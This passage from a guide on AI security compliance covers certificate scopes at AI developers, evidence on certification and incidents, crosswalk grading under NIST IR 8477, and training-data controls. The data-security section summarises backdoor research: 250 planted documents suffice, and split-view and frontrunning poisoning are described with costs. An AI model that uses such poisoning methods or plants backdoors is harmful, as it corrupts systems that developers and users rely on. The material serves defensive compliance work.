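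The wording that developers publish doesn't settle whether a certificate covers training systems and stored weights. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the company's certificate as covering an ISMS for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and its *Security & privacy* page names the same three services. A newer matrix, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, marks six enterprise products as in scope for ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 (the privacy extension) and SOC 2 (an accountants' report on a service provider's controls). The six include ChatGPT for Healthcare and the coding assistant Codex. Two more products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, have only two of the three marks. The matrix doesn't mention training systems or stored weights. They could still fall within the ISMS as supporting infrastructure, but a buyer can't assume so.

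OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 system has a wider scope, covering the company's consumer and business products and its models. However, ISO/IEC 42001 is much less specific about how to secure model weights, so readers worried about weights may take too much reassurance from the inclusion of models.

Anthropic lists certificates for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs readers to its trust portal for copies. It announced the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the same standard, dated 21 October 2025, but the entry doesn't state the scope, so a buyer needs the certificate itself to check what it covers.

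Schellman, an auditing firm, gave Microsoft a *Certificate of Registration* that, for example, has a number, a list of locations and a scope that covers Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". It also cites version 2024.01 of the Statement of Applicability, so a buyer can ask for that version. Large suppliers may hold several certificates. Salesforce publishes one certificate and statement for Slack and others for the rest of its services.

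A buyer who cares about the model as well as the product built on it should ask for the following.

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| The certificate | Edition, expiry date, certification body and its accreditation, and whether the scope includes model training or only named products |
| The Statement of Applicability, in the version that the certificate cites | Controls added from outside Annex A for weights and training data, and whether the supplier has implemented them |
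| A list of the places that hold copies of the weights | Which of them are inside the certified scope |
| The risk assessment entries for weight theft, data poisoning and prompt injection | The rating, the owner, the treatment and any risk that the supplier has accepted |
| A summary of the latest audit | The date, whether the auditors sampled any AI systems, and which faults remain open |

Suppliers may be unwilling to share the risk entries because they describe the suppliers' weak points. Some may show them under a confidentiality agreement or answer written questions instead. If a supplier won't say whether its training cluster is in scope, the buyer should assume it isn't.

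Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that auditors of the leading AI developers should examine the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. A certificate that covers only a few products cannot support claims about the whole organisation.

### Evidence on whether certification prevents incidents

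The evidence that certified companies suffer fewer incidents is thin. *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, published by the training company PECB, presents the absence in its title as a sign that certification works. But it also reports that only about 24,000 companies in the world held a certificate in 2014, so a short list of breached companies could easily include none of them even if certification had no effect.

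Comparing incident rates between certified and uncertified companies is difficult because companies choose whether to certify. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) found that larger and more innovative firms were more likely to hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and that almost half of the certified firms were in information and communication services. Such firms probably attract more attacks than a small builder does, but they can also afford better defences, so a simple comparison could make certification look worse or better than it is. In a separate survey, Mirtsch and colleagues asked 125 certified German companies about the effects they had experienced. The answers show what those companies believe, but the survey included no uncertified group for comparison.

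Incidents can also lead to certification. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same organisations in successive years. Those that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their adherence to basic controls by the next interview. *Closing the resilience gap*, a summary of the survey by the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, reports that they were also more likely to gain certification to ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme for basic technical controls. Researchers who recorded certificates and past incidents at a single point in time might wrongly conclude that certification attracts attackers.

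Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to get around this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021 and analysed the 993 that knew of a government security directive issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The relationship reversed when they used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect incidents only through the precautions a firm takes. The variable was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the directive. For the firms at greatest risk, adopting all six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and regular updates, cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

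This is reasonable evidence that precautions help, though the size of the effect is less certain. Firms that had fully implemented the directive reported an average of 15.8 of 20 precautions, compared with 14.7 for the others, and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49% of the others. Firms that follow a directive in full may also be more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, and the estimated effect of the precautions would include the effect of that care. Incidents included attempted attacks that the firm had to handle. The study didn't test certification, but Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard that found mixed effects of ISO/IEC 27001 on the technical security of Norwegian grid operators.

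The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* cites insurance data showing that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a claim. Careful organisations are probably more likely to join the scheme, so the scheme may not account for all of the difference. The figure also does not apply to ISO/IEC 27001, which, unlike Cyber Essentials, leaves the choice of controls to the organisation.

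In *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), Malliouris and Simpson found positive stock returns around 145 Cyber Essentials awards and negative returns around 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Share prices reflect costs and expectations as well as security, so these results are weak evidence about breaches.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of individual controls and may be the most useful guide for someone reading a certificate. It concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. For example, multi-factor authentication reduced the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but had the weakest effect of 11 controls when an insurance broker compared whole organisations. Patching speed was consistently among the best predictors of incidents. A Statement of Applicability records only that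 a developer manages vulnerabilities, so a buyer should also ask how many days the developer takes to patch a critical flaw on the machines that hold the model weights.

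## Matching a practice to a clause and grading the match

A crosswalk matches security work, which engineers describe in their own words, to the control numbers that assessors look for. Whoever draws one up has to decide which number belongs to each piece of work and how close the match is, but many published crosswalks leave out the second decision. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that a table may show that two items are related without showing whether they are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. Their report, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), gives a method for recording the relation. They wrote it for matching one published document to another, but it also works for a company's own list of practices.

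### The procedure

The crosswalk's author first writes down who will use it, what for, what kinds of items it compares and in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can be enough, such as "Our customer's assessor needs to know which Annex A controls our training practices satisfy." Each practice then goes through five steps.

1. State the practice as something checkable. "We apply least privilege to training" is too vague to fail. "Each service account in the training pipeline can reach only the datasets that the register lists for it" can fail, because a tester can use the account to request another dataset. (A service account is a login for a program.)
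2. Find candidate clauses. Scarfone and colleagues suggest also working backwards from the clauses, which sometimes turns up a match the author had missed.
3. Name the relation, using the table below.
4. Write the reason, including which part of the clause the practice leaves out.
5. Attach the evidence, with its date and the systems it covers. Booth and colleagues give signed statements about the integrity and provenance of training datasets as an example.

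| Relation | Term in IR 8477 | Meaning | Does the practice satisfy the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Both have the same content, though perhaps not the same words | Yes |
| Contained in | Subset of | The clause includes everything in the practice and more | Not by itself |
| Contains | Superset of | The practice includes everything in the clause and more | Yes |
| Overlaps | Intersects with | Each includes something the other lacks | Not by itself |
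| None | No relationship | They have nothing in common | No |

The relation between two items can depend on whether the author compares their wording, meaning or results. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework each have an outcome on managing identities and credentials, and the two differ only in word order and in the use of "users" or "individuals". They overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. Comparing results usually works best for a security crosswalk, because an assessor wants to know what happens when someone carries out the practice.

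A second expert should review a sample of the matches before the author completes the rest. On the web page for *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the SP 800-53 catalogue, NIST warns that this kind of analysis can be subjective and tells readers not to "assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables".

### Why direction matters

A practice that covers only part of what a clause requires contributes to that clause but doesn't satisfy it. For example, a company might limit its service accounts to named datasets but let every engineer read everything. It has fully carried out the practice of restricting service accounts, but it still fails a clause that requires least privilege for everyone.

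NIST used to match its controls to ISO/IEC 27001 by main topic, according to an appendix to the previous edition of SP 800-53, reproduced in *international information security standards*. When ISO and IEC revised their standard in 2013, NIST corrected its tables by switching to a stricter test, whether carrying out one control would satisfy the intent of the other. For example, ISO control A.6.1.1 required an organisation to define and allocate all security responsibilities. The matching NIST control, PM-10, had three parts, only one of which was about assigning people to roles. NIST therefore marked the match with an asterisk to show that A.6.1.1 didn't fully satisfy PM-10. Under the stricter test, NIST found no counterpart in the 2013 Annex A for input validation (SI-10) or for software and information integrity (SI-7), both of which it now proposes to include in its overlay for predictive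 AI.

Scarfone and colleagues offer a second set of relations that describe how one item helps to achieve another. An item can be integral to the other, a prerequisite for it, or just one example of how to achieve it. Scarfone and colleagues allow "subset of" to be converted automatically to "integral to", but that would often be too strong for a company's own practices. For instance, a developer could achieve much the same separation without a register by keeping each dataset on a separate machine, so "example of" would be more accurate for the register.

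### One practice against five entries

The practice on service accounts has several plausible matches.

| Entry | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 AC-06, least privilege, as tailored in the January 2026 outline | Contained in | AC-06 also covers people and every other process in the system |
| SP 800-218A, PO.5.1.R3 | Contained in, or overlaps | R3 covers all components of the development environments, but the datasets may be stored elsewhere |
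| Annex A 5.15, access control | Contained in | 5.15 covers the rules for all physical and logical access |
| Annex A 8.2, privileged access rights | None, for ordinary accounts | 8.2 is about administrator-type rights |
| Annex A 8.3, information access restriction | Contained in | 8.3 covers access to all information, and the restrictions have to follow the organisation's access policy |

The company's practice is not "equal" to AC-06, although its wording is close to the draft guidance. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to "only specific datasets, model artifacts and compute resources". This is advice about part of the control, and the company's practice covers only the datasets. The company can use the match before the overlay is final because the general discussion of AC-06, reproduced in the Center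 for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, already applies least privilege to system processes as well as people.

NIST's outline also links AC-06 to data poisoning (NISTAML.013). An account that can only read a dataset cannot poison it, so the register has to distinguish read access from write access. If the company limits only read access, the practice still matches AC-06 but does little against data poisoning.

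PO.5.1.R3 recommends protecting "all training pipelines, model registries, and other components" in the development environments according to least privilege. If the datasets are in a company-wide store outside those environments, R3 covers only part of the practice and the relation becomes an overlap. Working backwards from the profile leads to a better match, PS.1.2, which covers protecting training data from unauthorised access and modification wherever the data are stored.

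For Annex A, copying an existing crosswalk would save time but could introduce false matches. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* matches AC-06 to 5.15, 5.18, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.18. The match to 8.2 would be wrong for the company, because AC-06 covers administrators and the company's practice doesn't. Matches don't carry over between crosswalks unless every step is equal or runs in the right direction. Experts also disagree about individual rows. NIST's older appendix matched the ISO control on restricting access to information, now 8.3, to AC-3 and AC-24 but not to AC-6.

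The company can use the same evidence for every match: the register, which names the person who approved each entry, an export of the storage system's permissions, and a dated test in which each account requests a dataset that isn't on its list. This saves a lot of work, even though the practice doesn't fully satisfy any of the five matched entries.

### What a coverage percentage counts

Suppose a company compares 40 practices with Annex A. Six are equal to a control, eight fall wholly inside one, 18 partly overlap with one and eight have no match. The company could report its "coverage" as 15% if it counts only the equal matches, 35% if it also counts the practices that fall wholly inside a control, or 80% if it counts partial overlaps as well.

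| What counts as covered | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal only | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Equal or wholly inside | (6 + 8) ÷ 40 | 35% |
| The same, with each partial overlap counted as half | (6 + 8 + 9) ÷ 40 | 57.5% |
| The same, with each partial overlap counted in full | (6 + 8 + 18) ÷ 40 | 80% |

The increase from 35% to 80% comes entirely from counting the 18 partial overlaps. In the 80% figure, a practice that shares one sentence with a control counts as much as one that matches it completely. The company should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate the percentages themselves.

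All four percentages measure the share of the company's practices that correspond to part of the standard, but a customer could easily misread them as the share of the standard that the company satisfies. If the six practices graded equal match six different controls, they satisfy six of the 93 in Annex A, or about 6%. Several partial matches might together satisfy more controls, but someone has to check each control.

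Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations mainly for documents with relatively few partial overlaps. In a list where 18 of 40 practices are labeled "overlaps", readers learn very little from the label, and the written reasons become the most useful part of the crosswalk.

Coverage percentages also depend on the denominator. The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, found that evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 also supports 163 controls in SP 800-53. Its *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO 27001:2022* reports this as 54.3% of 300 controls, while its *ISO 27001:2022 covers 16.1% of NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* divides the same 163 by 1,014, which probably includes control enhancements. The vendor's reviewers also rejected nearly two-thirds of candidate matches (342 of 536), which suggests that an unreviewed crosswalk may contain many bad matches.

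An average score can also hide gaps in individual clauses. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* gives expert scores for how well SP 800-53 addresses each of 117 ISO clauses, with an average of 84.5%. It rates 78 clauses "full", but that band starts at 85%, so SP 800-53 may not address part of a "full" clause. A certification auditor can raise a fault over that part, whatever the average.

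### Who makes the published crosswalks

NIST runs the National Online Informative References Program (OLIR), a public collection of mappings to its own documents. Experts inside and outside NIST write and submit the mappings. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) calls the program a "consistent and authoritative" way to specify relationships. That description fits the format better than the individual matches, because the program accepts mappings that only pair two items as well as mappings that name the relation between them. A reader should check who submitted a mapping and which type it is.

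SC 27, ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on information security, prepared ISO/IEC TS 27103:2026, which explains how an organisation can fit the two bodies' standards into a cybersecurity framework. It sets out a framework with five functions, much like NIST's, and lists relevant ISO and IEC clauses beside each category. It doesn't state how each clause relates to its category, and some rows are of limited use. For "protective technology" it cites all of clause 8 of ISO/IEC 27002, which has 34 controls. For continuous monitoring of systems it cites only 6.8, which is about staff reporting security events, although the same standard has a control on monitoring activities (8.16). An annex breaks the categories down further and is a better starting point for a crosswalk.

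The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems. A working group wrote the matrix, which extends the association's older catalogue for cloud services. The draft *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, which the association released for public review in 2025, grades the matrix's alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 as full, partial or none. The draft also draws on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, so a reader should check whether a good grade depends on those two standards.

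The OWASP AI Exchange, an open-source guide to AI threats and controls, lists related standards under many of its controls and briefly notes how far each standard covers the control. These notes are closer to the written reasons that IR 8477 recommends than a bare list of clause numbers would be, but they are the contributors' own judgements.

### Testing the scores in gap studies

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports how many of the matrix's 247 controls have a full counterpart, a partial one or none in five other frameworks. The third column below is the sum of the full and partial matches.

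| Framework | Full counterpart | Full or partial counterpart | Stars awarded for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 85% | 99% | 5 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 59% | 98% | 4 |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | 28% | 58% | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 20% | 66% | 3 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 7% | 55% | 2 |

The counts are more useful than the stars, which don't follow from either column. AIUC-1 gets four stars although 42% of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in it, while the AI Act gets three with 34% missing. Bregkou explains that 97 of the 104 controls missing from AIUC-1 cover general security, which AIUC-1 leaves by design to ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards. This is reasonable, and without those 97, AIUC-1 has full counterparts for 70 of 150 controls, or 47%. But NIST's AI framework gets only two stars,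 even though Bregkou writes that it also leaves infrastructure security by design to another standard, SP 800-53.

The counts also measure coverage in only one direction. The 59% for ISO/IEC 42001 is the share of the matrix's controls that have a full counterpart in the standard. A company preparing for certification needs to know how much of the standard it would satisfy by implementing the matrix, which this figure doesn't measure.

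*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates existing lists of AI threats as "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and multi-agent systems. NIST's attack taxonomy gets one "yes" and six "partials", so it covers 14% of the dimensions if partial ratings count for nothing and 100% if they count in full. Cisco's own framework gets "yes" on all seven. Its developers chose the dimensions, several of which are also the framework's stated design principles, so a perfect score was almost inevitable. The ratings compare which threats each document describes, so they can't show whether following a document would make anyone more secure.

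### Existing catalogues or new controls

The reasons for reusing existing controls are mainly practical. NIST (2025) argues that mapping SP 800-53 controls to AI development practices lets developers build on what their organisations already do. Assessors know how to test AC-06, and the company with the service accounts can use its existing permission exports as evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance also built its AI catalogue on an older one. Only 13 of the AI catalogue's 247 controls are in the new model security domain, though other domains also contain some AI-specific controls.

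Supporters of new controls can point to attacks that the old ones barely address. The AI Controls Matrix has a control for prompt injection (AIS-15) and one for saving models in safe file formats (MDS-13), and Bregkou counts both among seven AI-specific controls that even AIUC-1 lacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work on AI security, drawing on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 experts. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a skilled adversary would, came second for cost-effectiveness. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh for importance. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments and helped to design the interviews. They disclose that more AI security standards could expand Irregular's market, and RAND, the research institute that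 reviewed the paper, gave the disclosure to the peer reviewers.

The choice is easier to make one control at a time, by asking whether a system could pass an assessment of the existing control while the attack still works. A service account with access to too much data already fails AC-06, so a new control would mostly add paperwork. But a chatbot could satisfy SI-10 by rejecting every malformed input and still follow hidden instructions in a well-formed email. The company therefore needs its own control for that attack, with a stated set of attacks to cover and a limit on what the model can do if one succeeds. The eight unmatched practices in the invented list can also go into the crosswalk as the company's own controls, with "none" in the relation column.

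## Securing training data

Organisations have to protect training data against tampering and theft. The fullest statement of common practice against both is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In July 2026, the New Zealand agency's page for the document, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), still dated it 23 May 2025 and showed no later version.

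The document is guidance, so an organisation that needs control numbers has to find them elsewhere. SP 800-218A adds six tasks to NIST's framework for ordinary software, and four of them (PS.1.2 and the three under PW.3) concern data. NIST has not yet given advice on AI for most of the relevant SP 800-53 controls, so an assessor has only their general wording. The table gives the closest matches.

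| Practice | SP 800-218A | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | What the clauses leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the source | PW.4.4 | SI-10(05) | 5.21, in part | A.7.3 | How to decide whether a source deserves trust |
| Record origin | PW.3.2 | SR-04 | None specific | A.7.5 | A way to prove the record when the origin is uncertain |
| Hash and sign | PS.1.2, PW.3.1 | SI-07 | 8.24, in part | None specific | Whether the data was clean at the time of hashing |
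| Screen for poisoning | PW.3.1 | SI-10, in part | None specific | A.7.4, in part | A method, and how much missed poison counts as failure |
| Restrict and log changes | PS.1.2 | AC-06, CM-05, AU-02 | 5.12, 8.3, 8.12, 8.15 | A.7.2, in part | Poison that arrives by an authorised route |
| Minimise personal data | None specific | SI-12(02), SI-19(06) | 8.11; 8.33 for test data | A.7.6, in part | How much protection is enough |
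| Delete securely | None specific | MP-06 | 8.10 | A.7.2, in part | What the model has already learned from the data |

### Vetting sources and recording origin

NSA advises organisations to use authoritative sources where they can, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign the certification. Organisations learn more by asking how the supplier checked and what it found.

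Public data needs different checks depending on how the publisher distributes it.

- Datasets published as lists of web addresses are open to split-view poisoning, the replacement of content on expired domains mentioned earlier. NSA puts the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. The curator can publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each item, and the developer can discard any download that doesn't match.
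- Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits pages just before a snapshot, so that nobody has time to undo the edits. NSA cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The publisher can copy pages in random order or hold edits for review, but a developer can do little except choose snapshots that a trusted party has checked.
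- A raw web crawl has no curator and no original version to hash. NSA suggests trusting an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many websites. This works less well for text, because much of the useful text on the web appears in only one place. NSA recommends that organisations without the resources for proper checks avoid web-crawled data for now.

SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but the organisation decides which sources to trust. The company whose model answers customers' email would naturally choose its own mail archive, but customers wrote much of that archive, and anyone can add to it by sending an email. An attacker could send messages designed to corrupt the model for months and wait for the next round of training, and the company would still satisfy SI-10(05). Training only on messages from customers with a purchase history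 would make this attack harder, though not impossible.

ISO/IEC 42001 is less restrictive. According to Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), A.7.3 requires the organisation to document how it acquires and selects data. A company could meet this requirement even if it chose its data poorly, as long as it documented the choice carefully.

The next step is to record where each dataset came from and what has happened to it since. PW.3.2 allows for data of unknown origin because Booth and colleagues accept that verification isn't always possible. SR-04 requires valid provenance records for the systems, components and data the organisation names. A.7.5 requires a documented process for recording provenance, and under Schellman's checklist the organisation must decide whether it needs verification.

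NSA recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger for tracking training data, in which nobody can change an old entry without detection. If someone permanently crops an image, for example, the new version gets its own entry. A well-kept spreadsheet could satisfy PW.3.2 but not NSA's advice, so a crosswalk shouldn't treat the two as equivalent. After an incident, either kind of record lets the developer find every model that used the bad source. The developer can also share some of the record with customers through the dataset fields of a bill of materials.

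Open Security Architecture's *ISO 42001:2023 Control Mappings*, an unofficial crosswalk, matches A.7.5 to both SR-04 and SR-11. The match to SR-04 is reasonable, but SR-11 is mainly about keeping out counterfeit components and does little to show where the emails in a company's training data came from.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code, so a developer who keeps the original hash somewhere safe can detect later changes. A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign that version. NSA recommends signing the original dataset and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. It prefers signature methods that should resist quantum computers. It also recommends checking the training database's certificate before each run and aborting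 the run if the check fails.

SI-07 is the closest SP 800-53 control. It requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information that the organisation specifies, and a planned response to any changes they find. SI-07 is in the moderate baseline, so the email company may already have such a tool, though perhaps only for operating system files. The match to SI-07 is good only if the tool also checks the training datasets. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on the use of cryptography (8.24), but it doesn't specifically require hashing datasets.

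The A.7 controls don't specifically require tamper detection either. Open Security Architecture matches SI-07 to A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.6, which cover testing and operating an AI system. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore document its data thoroughly and still be unable to detect that someone had edited it.

A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, but the data may already have been poisoned by then. If an attacker's emails entered the archive in March and the company signed the dataset in April, every later check would pass. The check would fail if an engineer removed those emails without re-signing the dataset. A crosswalk that cites SI-07 as a control against data poisoning should limit the claim to changes made after hashing.

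### How many planted documents are enough

This limitation would matter less if attackers had to control a large share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the absolute number of planted documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They tested each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

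The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

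Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what the email company does. The number of planted examples again mattered most to the attack's success. In one test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) has since shown that a backdoor planted only in pretraining data, at 0.1% of the data or less, can survive later training on clean data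 in models of up to 4 billion parameters without showing up in ordinary capability tests.

The results count against NSA's suggestion to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. NSA limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents in a corpus of billions of words is surely few, and more clean text didn't prevent the attack. Continued training on clean data looks more promising, although Souly and colleagues found that its effect varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

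The results also mean that any acceptance rule based on percentages is unsafe. A developer might accept a dataset if it believes 99.9% of documents are clean, but the remaining 0.1% of a million documents is 1,000, four times the number of poisoned documents that worked in the experiment.

### Screening for poison

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences against poisoning into three groups: removing suspicious examples before training, reducing their influence during training, and detecting or correcting a poisoned model afterwards. The last group requires access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A company that only rents a model through an online interface therefore can't use these methods and has to rely on the supplier.

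PW.3.1, on analysing data before use, mainly covers the first group. Booth and colleagues list possible methods, including anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest that developers consider having people examine the data. They do not define what results are acceptable, and NSA calls filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

Whether human review is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the dataset. If an attacker has hidden 250 documents among 100 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. If the attacker has hidden 250 messages among 50,000 customer emails, a reviewer who reads only 500 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but would still have to recognise it as malicious.

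A.7.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 is often the best ISO match, and Schellman gives checks for data poisoning as an example under it. But the control leaves the organisation to define its own data quality requirements, so the email company could define quality as complete messages with the right labels and meet A.7.4 without checking for poisoned data. NIST's SI-10 is a weaker match because a harmful email can be well formed, as with prompt injection.

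NSA wants developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works. Developers can test a filter by planting harmless marked examples in a copy of the dataset and counting how many it catches. "The filter caught 180 of 200 planted examples on 3 November" is much better evidence than "we screen all training data", but it covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

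Monitoring a model's accuracy is less helpful. NSA advises that gradual changes in accuracy usually indicate data drift, meaning that real inputs have moved away from the training data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. But a backdoor may not affect accuracy until someone uses the trigger. PW.8.2 recommends retesting a model after retraining it or adding a data source, but the tests have to look for hidden behaviour as well as accuracy.

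PW.3.3, on adversarial samples, mainly helps teach a model to cope with hostile inputs. It doesn't remove poisoned data that an attacker has planted. Developers should label adversarial samples clearly, because a filter for poisoned data could otherwise remove them.

### Restricting and logging changes

Once a dataset has passed the checks, as few people and programs as possible should be able to change it. The main matches are PS.1.2 and AC-06, as in the earlier example of service accounts. Of the other controls NIST proposes for its overlay, CM-05 covers restrictions on changes and AU-02 covers event logging. A useful log shows who changed which records, when they did so, and who approved the change. The machines that run the training also need their own protection.

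Many organisations classify information mainly by how secret it is, which works badly for training data. A public dataset has no secrets to protect, but a developer still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. NIST SP 800-218A therefore recommends, under PS.1.2, monitoring the integrity of all training data but the confidentiality of non-public data only. Annex A 5.12 of ISO/IEC 27001 also allows for this distinction, because it bases classification on confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a company's classification scheme has only "public", "internal" and "secret", it probably matches 5.12 in name only for public training data.

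Control 8.12, on data leakage prevention, helps protect against someone copying customers' emails, but not against poisoning, in which an attacker inserts data. A crosswalk should therefore cite it only for confidentiality.

*ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the new guidance on AI threats, points out that the standard concentrates on detecting attacks, although general-purpose controls can also work against attacks that nobody has noticed. For example, limiting write access stops an intruder with an ordinary staff account from editing the dataset, even if no filter would have recognised the edits. It doesn't stop a customer who sends poisoned emails, because the company itself copies those emails into the dataset.

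### Minimising personal data

Personal data that never enters the training set can't leak from the model. NSA suggests masking, which replaces real details with realistic false ones. The email company could replace each customer's name and account number while keeping the complaint about a late parcel. Masking lowers the risk but may not remove it, since an unusual complaint can identify the person who made it. The company should hash the masked version separately, because masking changes the file.

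SP 800-218A has no task for minimising personal data in training data, since it leaves privacy to other frameworks. In SP 800-53, SI-12(02) requires organisations to use techniques that minimise personal data in testing, training and research. "Training" in that control could mean staff training, so a crosswalk should state that the company applies the control to model training. NIST's proposal to include SI-12(02) in the AI overlay supports applying it this way.

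Annex A 8.11 covers masking only as far as the organisation's policies and the law require it. Control 8.33, on test information, fits the emails that the company sets aside to evaluate its model, but not the training set.

SI-19(06), differential privacy, is stricter because it provides a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about any single record, but at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 and the guarantee is very weak. When training a model, the developer usually limits how much each example can affect the weights and then adds random noise. More noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less accurate.

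A crosswalk that claims differential privacy should state ε and what counts as one record. Suppose a company protects each email with ε = 0.5 and one customer has written 40 emails. The guarantee for all of that customer's emails together is only ε = 20, which means that including them could change the probability of a given output by a factor of nearly 500 million. The company could truthfully say that it uses differential privacy while guaranteeing almost no protection to the customers who write most often.

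### Deleting data

NSA recommends erasing drives before reusing or retiring them. The options include overwriting the data and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data. NSA refers readers to NIST's SP 800-88 for choosing a method. The SP 800-53 control on sanitising storage media, MP-06, closely matches this recommendation. Annex A 8.10 is broader in one respect, because it requires deletion once the organisation no longer needs the information, even if the drive stays in use.

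Neither control specifically addresses what a model has already learned. A company can erase every copy of a customer's email and still run a model that repeats part of it. If a customer or contract requires complete deletion, the company may have to retrain the model without that data, so it needs provenance records that show which models used the data.

Deletion can also conflict with security. Under PS.1.2, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider keeping training data securely for later reference, and under RV.3.1 they note that reviewing it can help to identify the cause of a vulnerability. A stored hash can't replace the data in such an investigation, because nobody can reconstruct an email from its hash. NSA's append-only ledger also conflicts with deletion, though NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete older material from it. The email company could keep provenance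 entries and hashes in the ledger, store the emails separately, and delete the emails on a fixed date after it retires the last model trained on them, or earlier if the law requires it.

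## Securing training environments and model weights

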